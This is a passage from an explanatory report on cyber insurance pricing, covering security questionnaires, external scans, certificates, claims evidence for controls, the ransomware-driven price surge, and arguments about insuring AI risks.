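One focus group participant thought that a client's sector, turnover, number of employees and number of customers gave 80% of the answer on price. This is only one person's estimate, but it is consistent with how much filed premiums depend on revenue and industry. If it is right, even a perfect audit of security controls could provide only part of the remaining 20%.

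### Scans, cloud data and required controls

The focus group participants already used external scans from companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard. Scanning has since become routine, especially at newer insurers such as Coalition and At-Bay, which scan applicants before selling them a policy and throughout its term.

Automation has also made some applications very short. Cowbell, which insures US businesses with up to $1 billion in revenue, asks four to seven questions for its basic product and gives an instant quote. For a product with limits of up to $5 million, it asks 11 questions and an underwriter must approve the quote. Even this longer application has less than half as many questions as the median form in the filings.

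Some insurers can also see data from inside a client's systems. In 2021, Google Cloud started a programme with the insurers Allianz and Munich Re in which customers could check how securely they had set up their cloud accounts and send the results to the insurers. This check is closer to an audit than a scan is, because it includes settings that outsiders can't see. But it covers only what the client runs on Google's service, and the client decides whether to share the results. The data on AI use that Trout and colleagues want insurers to collect from model providers would have the same two limits.

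It is less clear how these findings affect the price. One underwriter Woods interviewed did not consider automated tools useful for pricing, though that doesn't settle whether scan results predict claims. An insurer can more easily use a finding to set a condition, such as requiring the client to close an exposed connection before the policy starts.

After 2019, insurers increasingly made specific security controls a condition of cover. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Insurers still haven't agreed on a shared list of required controls. In March 2026, the Geneva Association recommended common standards for basic security and better data sharing, and called cyber insurance an "under-realised" way of governing security.

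### Certificates, audit reports and penetration tests

Many firms already pay for outside checks that an insurer could use, though these were not designed to estimate the chance of an insurance claim. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls as they stood on a single date or over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation, or a defined part of it, meets an international standard for managing security. A penetration test report lists the weaknesses that testers found in the systems they were allowed to attack.

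Insurers usually learn about audits and penetration tests from the client's answers on a form. In one Californian schedule, the insurer asks whether the client reviews its IT supplier's latest SAS 70 report, an older type of auditor's report that SOC reports have replaced. The client can answer yes even if the auditor found serious problems at the supplier. Insurers ask about penetration tests in much the same way. On one form in Romanosky and colleagues' sample, the client ticks a box to show how often it runs tests or scans, but the form has no question about the results.

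Certificates seem to earn only a small discount. An underwriter told Woods that accreditation to a standard would bring a "not necessarily massive discount". Only one of the questionnaires in the US filings mentioned an ISO standard, whereas almost all mentioned the payment card rules. This may be because a breach of card data leads to penalties and other costs the insurer would have to cover, while the benefit of a well-run management system is harder to trace in claims.

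Penetration test reports contain more detail, and a breach response specialist in the focus group said insurers would ideally see them. Nurse and colleagues add that insurers might not fully trust reports they did not commission. The results are also hard to compare. An excellent tester may find 20 weaknesses at a careful firm, as many as an average tester finds at a careless one. If the careful firm has since fixed all 20, an insurer that ranks clients by the number of findings would misjudge its risk.

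These practices fall well short of pricing by audit, in which the insurer would receive the findings, have grounds to trust them and know from claims how much to change the premium. Insurers typically see no findings for small clients and may see some for large ones, but an underwriter then decides how much weight to give them, with little claims evidence to go on. Most cyber premiums in the filings are based on the client's size and industry, and many are adjusted for what the client reports about its own security.

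### After the policy is sold

Insurers learn even less once cover begins. The focus group said that insurers gather little or no data between the sale and the renewal, although newer insurers now collect some through scans. A client typically has to report an acquisition only if it exceeds a threshold, such as 15% of revenue. One underwriter said that a university could buy a tiny payment processor, which would transform its risk, and the insurer might never hear about it.

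Renewal doesn't always correct this. Some large clients' brokers submit a form that covers only whether the business has changed or made any claims. One underwriter argued that a client that has made no security improvements in 12 months should pay more, because attackers will have improved their methods. But the underwriter conceded that an insurer that raised the price by 5% or 10% would lose the client to a competitor willing to charge last year's price.

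An insurer may therefore not examine a client's security closely until the client makes a claim. This happened in *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), a case in a federal court in Illinois. When International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, applied to Travelers for a cyber policy, its chief executive signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for administrator access. In May 2022, soon after the policy began, the company suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and concluded that multi-factor authentication protected the company's firewall but not its servers.

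In July, Travelers asked the court to rescind the policy, or treat it as if it had never existed. It argued that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. The policyholder agreed to the rescission in August and was left without cover for the attack. The case shows that an insurer can remove cover by seeking rescission, but because the court never ruled on the disputed facts, it doesn't show how a judge would treat a partly true answer.

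According to Travelers, the control determined whether it offered cover at all, so charging the company more afterwards would not have solved the problem. The case also shows that a company can have a control in place but not on the systems where it matters. An external scan could easily have missed this gap, because the unprotected servers may not have been visible from outside. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have found it before Travelers sold the policy.

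Checking clients' answers only after a claim is cheaper, but it can lead the insurer to misjudge its clients' risk. Suppose that clients with multi-factor authentication have an expected loss of $100 a year and those without it $200, and that one in five clients that report having it do not. The insurer charges every client that reports having it $100, but their average expected loss is $120. If the insurer pays every claim, it loses an average of $20 per client. If it rescinds the policy whenever a client without multi-factor authentication makes a claim, it pays out an average of only $80 per client and returns premiums only to the few clients whose policies it rescinds. An insurer that catches every false answer after a claim therefore has little financial reason to check answers before the sale, unless its reputation for refusing claims starts to drive customers away.

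## Whether security findings predict cyber claims

Insurers that check clients' answers only after a claim can still compare those answers with who went on to claim, and work out which ones deserve a discount. Brokers and insurers have published several such comparisons, using questionnaires, external scans and certificates. The results suggest that security information can help an insurer identify its riskiest clients, but that it separates the others less well and gives little indication of how much a claim will cost. None of the studies isolates the effect of an audit.

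### Ratios from questionnaires

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) gives the most detailed ratios. The company, a large insurance broker, matched clients' answers to its security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question, it divided the chance of a cyber event among firms that answered no by the chance among firms that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the control were twice as likely to have an event. An event could be a paid claim or a notice to the insurer about an incident that caused no insured loss. About 9.6% of firms had an event during the year.

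Automated hardening had the highest ratio, 5.58. Firms with this control use tools that apply secure settings to their computers and restore the settings if they change. The next highest ratios were for managing administrator privileges on individual computers (2.92), advanced endpoint security (2.23), and a target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days (2.19). Advanced endpoint security is software that monitors laptops and other devices for attacks.

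Multi-factor authentication, which many insurers demand, did surprisingly badly. The ratio was 1.25 for firms that used it on all remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data. A ratio below 1 means that firms with the control had more events than firms without it. The ratio was higher, at 1.44, for firms that used it in all three places.

Marsh McLennan concludes that the authentication control works only when a firm uses it broadly, which is plausible but doesn't explain why partial use should be worse than none. If the 1.44 compares firms that answered yes three times with all the others, firms that protected administrator accounts but left gaps elsewhere must have had the highest event rate of any group. The control is unlikely to have caused this. The difference may be chance, or firms that attackers often target may have been quicker to protect administrator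 accounts. If any firms answered the questionnaire after an incident, the incident may also have led them to add the control.

### From a ratio to a premium

An insurer can't put a ratio of 5.58 straight into a price. It also needs to know how many of its clients have the control. If a share s of clients have it and the ratio is R, these relativities keep the average client at 1:

with the control = 1 / (s + (1 − s) × R)

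without the control = R / (s + (1 − s) × R)

In the questionnaire data, 96% of firms had automated hardening. The relativity for those firms is therefore 1 / (0.96 + 0.04 × 5.58), or about 0.85. For firms without it, the relativity is 5.58 times as high, or about 4.7. This assumes that events cost the same in both groups.

| Control | Ratio | Firms that have it | Relativity with it | Relativity without it | Share of premiums that moves |
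|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 0.85 | 4.7 | 15% |
| Managed administrator privileges | 2.92 | 35% | 0.44 | 1.30 | 19% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% | 0.82 | 1.83 | 15% |
| High-severity patching target of seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 0.53 | 1.15 | 11% |
| Yearly phishing exercises | 1.76 | 89% | 0.92 | 1.62 | 7% |

The last column shows the share of total premium that would shift from clients with the control to clients without it, if the insurer had previously charged everyone the same. Hardening has a ratio two and a half times that of endpoint security, but pricing on either would shift about 15% of premiums. Pricing on the management of administrator privileges would shift more, because many firms do it and many don't.

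Insurers have good reason to refuse or surcharge the few firms without hardening, but checking for it doesn't help them tell the other 96% apart. An auditor sent to check would usually confirm what the insurer could have assumed. By contrast, a firm that meets the patching target would earn a 47% discount, while a firm that misses it would pay only 15% more.

Even a 47% discount may not cover the cost of an audit. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), 1.54% of policies from the insurer Coalition led to a claim in 2025, and the average claim cost $116,000. That makes the expected loss about $1,790 per policy, 47% of which is roughly $850. The cheapest security audit Panda and colleagues found cost $5,000.

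Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying its ratios for different controls, because firms that have one control tend to have others. An insurer might still hope to earn back the cost by checking several controls at once and multiplying their ratios, much as Hartford Steam Boiler multiplies its 15 marks. If it multiplied the ten highest ratios, it would conclude that a firm with none of those controls was about 2,000 times as likely to have an event as a firm with all ten.

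### What else could produce the ratios

The hardening ratio depends on the very small group of firms without hardening. If the overall event rate of 9.6% applies, about 45% of these firms had an event that year, compared with 8% of firms with hardening. In a sample of 500 firms, only 20 would lack hardening, and nine of those would have had an event. The true event rate for firms without hardening could therefore plausibly be from 26% to 66%, and the ratio from about 3 to 8. Hardening also had the highest ratio among many questions, and the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high.

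Differences between industries can produce a ratio above 1 even if a control has no effect. Among manufacturers, 83% had advanced endpoint security and 7.0% had an event, compared with 63% and 18.8% in education. If an insurer covered equal numbers of both and the software had no effect, firms without it would still have an event rate 1.25 times as high as firms with it, because a larger share of them would be schools and universities. The study found the same ratio for multi-factor authentication on remote logins. Industry alone could not produce a ratio of 2.23 or 5.58, but firms also differ in size, budget and management, and the study looked at each control separately without adjusting for any of these.

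In *Effective cyber hygiene* (2023), the actuaries Toh, Wood and Xiong suggest that some controls may predict claims because they indicate how mature a firm's security is overall. Firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for firms without it. This difference supports their suggestion, because authentication should help keep attackers out but has no obvious effect on whether a firm can recover its files afterwards. A well-run firm is more likely both to use authentication and to recover without paying.

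False answers have the opposite effect and make a useful control look weaker. Suppose half of an insurer's clients have a control, and those without it make three times as many claims. If one in five of the clients without it report that they have it, the measured ratio of claim rates falls from 3 to 2.25. An audit that caught the false answers would restore it to 3. Some answers also leave out information an insurer would want, even when they are true. The patching question covers only the firm's target, so a firm can truthfully report a seven-day target that it regularly misses.

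The studies also include only firms that were able to buy insurance. Toh and colleagues cite estimates that 6% to 13% of UK corporations have cyber cover, so the results may not hold for the rest. This matters less to an insurer, which only needs to know about its applicants. But insurers were already turning away firms without key controls during the period Marsh McLennan studied. A firm without hardening that still got cover may have had other strengths, so the ratio could understate the risk to an insurer that began accepting all such firms.

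### How long a ratio lasts

Two years later, the same broker announced an update in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Firms that regularly practised responding to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than firms that didn't. Firms with phishing-resistant authentication were 9% less likely to be breached than firms with other kinds of authentication.

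As ratios like the earlier ones, these are about 1.15 and 1.10. Both are much lower than 5.58, but this doesn't show that security controls had become less useful. The second ratio compares two groups that both use multi-factor authentication, so it measures the value of a better version of it. The earlier study also counted notices that led to no insured loss, while the update refers to material events and breach-related claims.

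The closest match between the 2023 figures and the update is for endpoint security. In the update, each additional 25 percentage points of a firm's workstations and laptops with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those falls compound, a firm with full coverage would have 34% less risk than a firm with none, a ratio of about 1.5. The 2023 ratio was 2.23, but it was for an older generation of the software and measured only whether a firm had it, not how many devices it covered.

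The order also changed. Hardening still ranked first, but administrator privileges (second in 2023) and patching (joint fourth) had dropped out of the top five. An insurer that had based its discounts on the 2023 list would have had reason to revise them within two years.

More firms adopted the controls between the two studies. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws from 53% to 89%. Simply having either control therefore did less to distinguish one client from another. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes the same change for multi-factor authentication.

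Whether this leaves an insurer short depends on why the control predicted claims. The 2023 ratio for having a target of patching critical flaws within seven days, 1.57, gives relativities of 0.79 with the target and 1.24 without it. Suppose an insurer keeps those relativities while the share of its clients with the target rises from 53% to 89%. If the target makes firms safer, claims fall along with premiums. If the target was only a sign of a careful firm, and other firms adopted it to get the discount, claims stay the same and the insurer collects 16% too little.

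### What scans add

The largest published test of external scans is *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. It covers 62,000 companies in 67 countries and more than 1,000 claims above a set size. Gallagher Re used a machine-learning model to rank the companies by their Bitsight scan results. The worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth.

The gap rose to 6.93 times when the model also used each company's revenue, industry, location and policy limit. Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) presents this gap as the effect of weak security controls, although Carrier Management (2024) gives both figures and explains the difference. Insurers already know a client's revenue and industry from the application, so the "almost seven times" figure overstates what they would gain by buying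 scans.

Scans did add to what insurers knew. The model ranked clients better with both kinds of data than with either alone. Gallagher Re calculated that removing the worst fifth of companies would have reduced the loss ratio by 16.35%. If those companies paid a fifth of the premiums, their loss ratio was about twice that of the others, and insurers would have had to charge them about twice as much to make them equally profitable. This is stronger evidence than a difference in claim rates, because a loss ratio accounts for what insurers charged. Gallagher Re also tested the model on data it had not used to build it.

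But the model could barely distinguish among the other 80% of companies. Companies with excellent external security made about as many claims as those with good security. An insurer could use this result to refuse or surcharge the worst applicants, but it has little basis for rewarding the best.

A study of Bitsight's overall security ratings found a similar pattern. For *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022), Marsh McLennan followed 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021. Most appeared in only one year, which gave almost 16,000 company-years and, at an incident rate of 2.35%, about 375 incidents. Ratings run from 300 to above 750. Compared with organisations rated 750 or higher, the likelihood of an incident was:

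| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident |
|---|---|
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 times |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 times |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 times |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 times |

The study used the rating at the start of each year, so it tested roughly the information an underwriter would have had before selling a policy. But it did not adjust incident rates for company size, and Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best single predictor of claims. For some components of the rating, risk seemed to fall as the grade got worse. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance and averaged neighbouring grades.

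Bitsight planned to use the results to improve its rating. An insurer that had built its discounts around the old rating would then have to test the new one. Gallagher Re found that scanning companies often give the same firm very different scores, so switching supplier could also change a client's price.

Scans are also harder to use for small firms. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) notes that many lack scan data because researchers can't reliably match internet addresses to their owners. The paper instead predicts data breaches from the technologies visible on a firm's website. It also finds that ransomware victims differ from other breach victims, so a score that predicts breaches in general may do worse on ransomware.

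### Predictions without a cause

Some of the best predictors of claims and incidents have little to do with security. Gallagher Re found that companies whose Bitsight records were compiled partly by hand were more likely to file a claim, whatever their revenue, though the manual work can't have made them less secure. In the model presented in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), a firm's location and average customer review score were among the strongest predictors of how many incidents it had.

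An insurer can use such patterns to set prices for as long as they last, but a company doesn't become harder to attack by improving its customer reviews. The calendar year was also among the strongest predictors in that model, which suggests the patterns may not last.

Other findings are harder to interpret. Gallagher Re found more claims among companies whose email filtering service was visible from outside, even though these services are meant to block attacks. It suspects that visibility indicates a badly configured service. An auditor could test this explanation by checking each client's configuration. If it were right, the insurer would have a reason to charge more and a fix to recommend.

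### Certificates and fewer claims

The largest figures are for Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies firms for basic protection in five technical areas. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites claims data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* (October 2024), the UK's cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92% and said the government could now prove the scheme worked. Uncertified organisations made 5 times as many claims as certified ones by the first figure, and 12.5 times as many by the second.

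The 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that firms get with the certificate, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). That policy covers only £25,000 and is open to organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so the figure doesn't measure how a certificate affects multimillion-pound claims.

Certified firms are also unusual. The Record reported that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1%. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that had held one and 516 that never had. On a ten-point scale, the first group rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 and the second at 3.7. The first group also thought it highly likely that they would have put the same protections in place without certification.

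If so, the certificate mostly identifies firms that were already careful. An insurer could still use it to rank clients as long as careless firms don't get certified, but a discount of 80% would give them a reason to.

The published claims figures do not show how much an outside check contributes, because they combine two levels of certification. For the basic certificate, a firm completes a self-assessment, which an outside body then reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor tests a sample of the firm's systems. When the lighting manufacturer Marl International moved from the basic certificate to the higher level, its IT manager said the assessment turned up things "that weren't quite right", which the company then fixed. Comparing claims between the two levels, among firms of similar size and industry, would come closer to measuring the value of an audit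 than any of the published figures do.

### The academic evidence

The peer-reviewed paper *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of how well security measures work. Seven came from universities and 11 from industry, and the industry studies were not peer-reviewed. The university studies mostly measured infected devices or abuse of a network, which may never lead to a claim. The studies that used claims data mostly came from brokers and insurers, including Coalition, where Woods and Seymour both work.

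Across studies, firms that exposed fewer systems to attackers and patched quickly tended to have fewer claims. The insurer Coalition found that clients running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim. At another insurer, At-Bay, 0.19% of firms running Microsoft Exchange claimed, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email. The email software may not explain this gap, because firms that run their own servers may also be older or more complex.

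Some risk comes from size alone. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Abuse of a hosting network is very different from an insurance claim, but the result fits Gallagher Re's finding that revenue and the number of internet addresses were the two best predictors of claims.

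Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Their best example is multi-factor authentication, which reduced the risk of account compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts. Marsh McLennan's ratio of 1.44 for whole firms amounts to a reduction of about 31%. One possible reason for the difference is that a firm with 1,000 accounts may leave a few unprotected, and an attacker needs only one. Marsh McLennan's clients may also face more capable attackers.

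If quality matters this much, the case for audits is stronger, because questionnaires and scans often miss quality. There is little direct evidence, though. Researchers have mostly studied what they could measure without a firm's cooperation, so there is least evidence about the internal controls an auditor would be best placed to examine.

Nearly everyone who produces this evidence has a commercial interest in the results. Marsh McLennan and Gallagher Re are brokers with their own risk models, and Bitsight sells the ratings that both firms tested. Woods and Seymour point out that companies are unlikely to publish studies in which their own products fail. They are somewhat reassured because the results favour routine maintenance over anything a firm can buy.

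Some commercial studies can't show whether security findings predict claims. *Quantifying ROI*, commissioned by the security company Sophos, analyses 282 claims from 232 organisations, all of which were using multi-factor authentication when they were attacked. The study shows that multi-factor authentication doesn't stop every attack, but it can't show how many attacks it prevents, because every organisation in the sample had made a claim.

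### Counting claims without their cost

Most of these studies count claims, but a premium also depends on what the claims cost. Chubb, a large insurer, reports that its average US cyber claim in 2024 was about $240,000 for clients with revenue under $100 million and $2.3 million for those with at least $1 billion. In NetDiligence (2025), a study of insurance claims, large companies made 2% of the claims but accounted for more than half of the costs. A relativity based only on the number of claims could therefore be badly wrong for large companies.

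Counting claims instead of losses can also rank controls in the wrong order. OffSeq's *Cyber Insurance Data Gives CISOs New Ammo for Budget Talks* summarises claims from manufacturers insured by Resilience, another cyber insurer. Ransomware made up 12% of the claims and 90% of the losses. A control that halved every other kind of claim would therefore prevent 44% of claims but only 5% of losses, while one that halved ransomware would prevent 6% of claims but 45% of losses. The first control would have a ratio of about 1.8 by Marsh McLennan's method, and the second about 1.06.

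Tested backups are one of the broker's 12 key controls, but its 2023 analysis gave no ratio for them because it covered only controls likely to have a large effect on how often attacks succeed. Yet being able to restore its files may make a firm's claim much smaller. An insurer that based its discounts on those ratios would give no discount for tested backups.

In the same Resilience data, badly configured multi-factor authentication accounted for 26% of losses, including a major ransomware attack. A firm with this fault could truthfully tell its insurer that it used multi-factor authentication. Audits look most promising for faults of this kind, although a few large losses can make up most of a figure like the 26%.

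### What a test of audits would need

An insurer could test directly whether audits predict claims by auditing a random sample of clients, leaving their premiums unchanged for a year, and comparing the claims of those that passed with those of clients that failed. It would have to warn clients about any serious faults, and their repairs would make the two groups more alike.

If half of an insurer's clients passed an audit, and 1% of those that passed and 2% of those that failed made a claim each year, the insurer would need about 4,600 clients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5,000 each, the audits would cost $23 million. Even then, the insurer would know that clients that failed were more likely to claim, but would have only a rough estimate of how much to change the price.

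An insurer with 500 clients that use AI agents would need about nine years to collect as much data at the same claim rates, and both the agents and the audits would have changed by then. It could learn faster by counting incidents too small to lead to a claim, but that would help with pricing only if small incidents predict expensive ones.

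## How cyber prices and losses moved with ransomware

An insurer that knew how its clients' risks compared could still lose money if claims rose for all of them at once. US cyber insurers learned this from ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a huge spike in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not anticipated. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling premiums for many clients.

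### The price rise

Data from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, show the price rise. The table covers insurers based in the US. Figures up to 2024 come from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), and 2025 figures come from *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The last column is premiums divided by the number of policies.

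| Year | Premiums | Change | Policies | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | n/a | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | +22% | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | +75% | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | +50% | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 0% | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | −2% | 4.37 million | $1,621 |
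| 2025 | $7.46 billion | +5% | 5.84 million | $1,277 |

The average premium rose 2.7-fold in two years. The average is only a rough guide to price, because more than half of the policies in 2024 were cheap add-ons to other kinds of insurance, and these add-ons together brought in 4% of premiums. If many of the policies added in 2025 were of this kind, the average would have fallen even without price cuts.

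The market's loss ratio rose above 50% during the ransomware surge and then fell back. It was 48.7% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Higher prices probably explain much of the drop after the surge. Losses in 2024 were about $790 per policy, equal to 115% of the average premium in 2020.

Most of the premium growth was outside the filed rate schedules. Between 2020 and 2022, US premiums rose by 46% in the admitted market and almost sixfold in the non-admitted market. Admitted insurers' share of US insurers' cyber premiums fell from 73% in 2020 to 39% in 2024, so the schedules that Romanosky and colleagues studied now cover a much smaller part of the market.

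### Why a correct ranking did not help

Because policies last a year, a surge in claims is expensive even for an insurer that raises its prices immediately. Suppose an insurer sells the same number of policies every month and has a loss ratio of 45%. On 1 January, the cost of claims doubles. If the insurer doubles its prices the same day, the policies it has already sold continue at the old price, so its premium income for the year rises by only half and its loss ratio is 60%. If it takes a year to double its prices, its loss ratio is 90% in the first year and 60% in the second.

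Audits of individual clients would not have prevented this, because even a correct relativity adjusts a base price that had become much too low.

Ransomware probably also changed which firms were riskier than others. Early cyber policies mostly covered data breaches, and firms that held more sensitive data paid more under Hartford Steam Boiler's 2015 manual. A manufacturer with few customer records would have looked safe, but ransomware can stop its production lines. An audit of how well the manufacturer protected its records would not have measured the risk of a shutdown.

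### Controls as a condition of cover

Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says insurers came to agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. In their plan for insuring AI, Trout and colleagues argue that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements earlier, insurers might have spread such controls sooner and lessened the surge.

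That is plausible, but the market data can't confirm it, because insurers raised prices and tightened requirements at about the same time. The best evidence that controls helped is that average ransom payments by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77% in 2024, a drop that NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. But the number of cyber claims that US insurers reported rose by almost 40% that year. If the controls worked, they seem to have done more to limit the damage than to prevent incidents.

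### Prices fall while losses rise

High prices attracted competition. NAIC cites an estimate from the broker Howden that global cyber prices had fallen 22% from their peak in mid-2022. Sources disagree about when US prices began to fall. NAIC dates the first quarterly fall to late 2024, while the rating agency AM Best counts eight consecutive quarters of cuts up to early 2026, which would put the first in spring 2024.

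Insurers could afford the price cuts because their claims and expenses together averaged about 70% of premiums, by Howden's estimate, which left a large profit. But losses then began to catch up with premiums. US insurers reported 20% more claims in 2025, while their premiums grew by only 5%. Claims per policy fell by about 10%, because the number of policies grew faster than the number of claims.

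The 53% loss ratio for 2025 may also prove too low. AM Best reports in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) that claims by third parties, such as customers who sue after a breach, are trending up 30%. These claims take longer to settle, so an insurer may not know for years whether it charged enough.

In 2020, higher losses led to higher prices almost immediately. This time, an AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News, losses were rising while prices were falling at an increasing rate. Insurers may cut prices to keep clients even as their loss ratios get worse. Trout and colleagues warn that the looser underwriting that comes with such competition sets up a larger price jump later.

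### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Losses may soon jump again. The broker Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Marsh's head of cyber for the US and Canada attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30% and 100%.

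If the cost of claims rose that much for a whole year and premiums stayed the same, a loss ratio of 53% would become 69% to 106%. One bad month doesn't establish that costs will rise that much for a year, and many incidents never lead to an insured loss. But each claim could also become more expensive. On one day in October, the Israeli response firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. Victims who wait for help may suffer longer shutdowns, which their insurers may have to pay for.

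Insurers had not yet responded with a general price rise. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that prices were still falling in early October, although *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) had reported in September that reductions were becoming harder to get. In November, the insurer Coalition warned that AI-assisted attacks could raise both claims and premiums, according to Underhill (2026) in *Coalition*.

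Some insurers were changing what they covered. In *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, Snape (2026) warned that low premiums might be hiding exclusions and lower limits for clients that depend on outside technology. In *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Rooprai and Saini (2026) described insurers rewriting policies as AI agents raised new questions about what counts as a hack.

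Security findings may stay valid longer than prices. In *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (Hinton, 2026), the head of cyber risk services at Travelers said that most ransomware groups have not needed AI to find new ways in. They still use vulnerable remote-access software and buy access from other criminals. Marsh's data also suggest that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, such as unpatched software, but that AI helps them do it much faster. Firms that fix those weaknesses should still be safer than firms that don't, but a target of patching within seven days will be less useful if attackers need only one day to exploit a flaw.

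### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who studies insurance, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, expect AI insurers to do no better than cyber insurers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) predicts that insurers will base AI premiums on crude measures such as a client's size and industry. These measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent, but they give clients little reason to invest in safety.

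**Data are scarce and quickly go out of date.** Firms had no duty to report most cyber incidents, and attackers kept changing their methods. AI incidents are also mostly unreported, and the technology changes fast. If a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim's insurer may never know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff think, however, that insurers may be able to build reliable models for visible and frequent accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

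The ransomware surge is strong evidence for this premise in cyber insurance, but the premise may be less true of AI. Trout points out that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant, and that insurers already know what some kinds of lawsuit cost. AI failures also often happen without an attacker who adapts to defences. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this point in principle but expect the pace of AI development to cancel out the advantage.

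**Insurers assess clients poorly.** Questionnaires don't measure how well a control works, and insurers rarely have the expertise to check. Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers therefore price by revenue and industry, and they expect AI systems to be even harder to assess.

The filed rate schedules support a weaker version of this premise, since many also adjust premiums for security. The premise is strongest for internal controls that neither a form nor a scan can verify, and most AI safeguards are of this kind.

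**Nobody knows which safeguards work best.** Insurers' claims records often don't show which controls a client had in place. Schwarcz and Wolff say this is partly because the lawyers insurers send to manage an incident sometimes don't want such details written down, in case someone uses them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff also see little agreement on AI safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red teaming.

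They also cite an IBM survey in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems. As with the claims that Sophos analysed, there is no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show that access controls reduce breaches.

The consensus on multi-factor authentication shows that insurers can agree to require a safeguard before they know how large a discount it deserves.

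**One event could hit too many clients.** Companies that deploy AI rely on the same few models, much as firms rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to exclude some AI risks or limit how much cover they sell, as cyber insurers do.

Reinsurance weakens the case for audits because it reduces what insurers gain from preventing losses. Cyber insurers protect themselves by passing much of their business to reinsurers, about 50% to 65% of global premiums in 2022 by one estimate that NAIC cites. Unless the reinsurer shares the cost of an audit, an insurer that passes on half of its losses pays the full cost but saves only $500 for every $1,000 of claims the audit prevents.

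Together, the premises make a good case against precise discounts for AI safety, at least in the near future, but a weaker case against refusing to insure the worst applicants.

### The gap between good and bad insurers

Trout and colleagues reply that some cyber insurers do much better than others. For each year, they compare the average loss ratio of the quarter of large US cyber insurers with the lowest ratios to that of the quarter with the highest. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They take this as a sign that insurers who choose clients carefully and help them with security face fewer and smaller claims.

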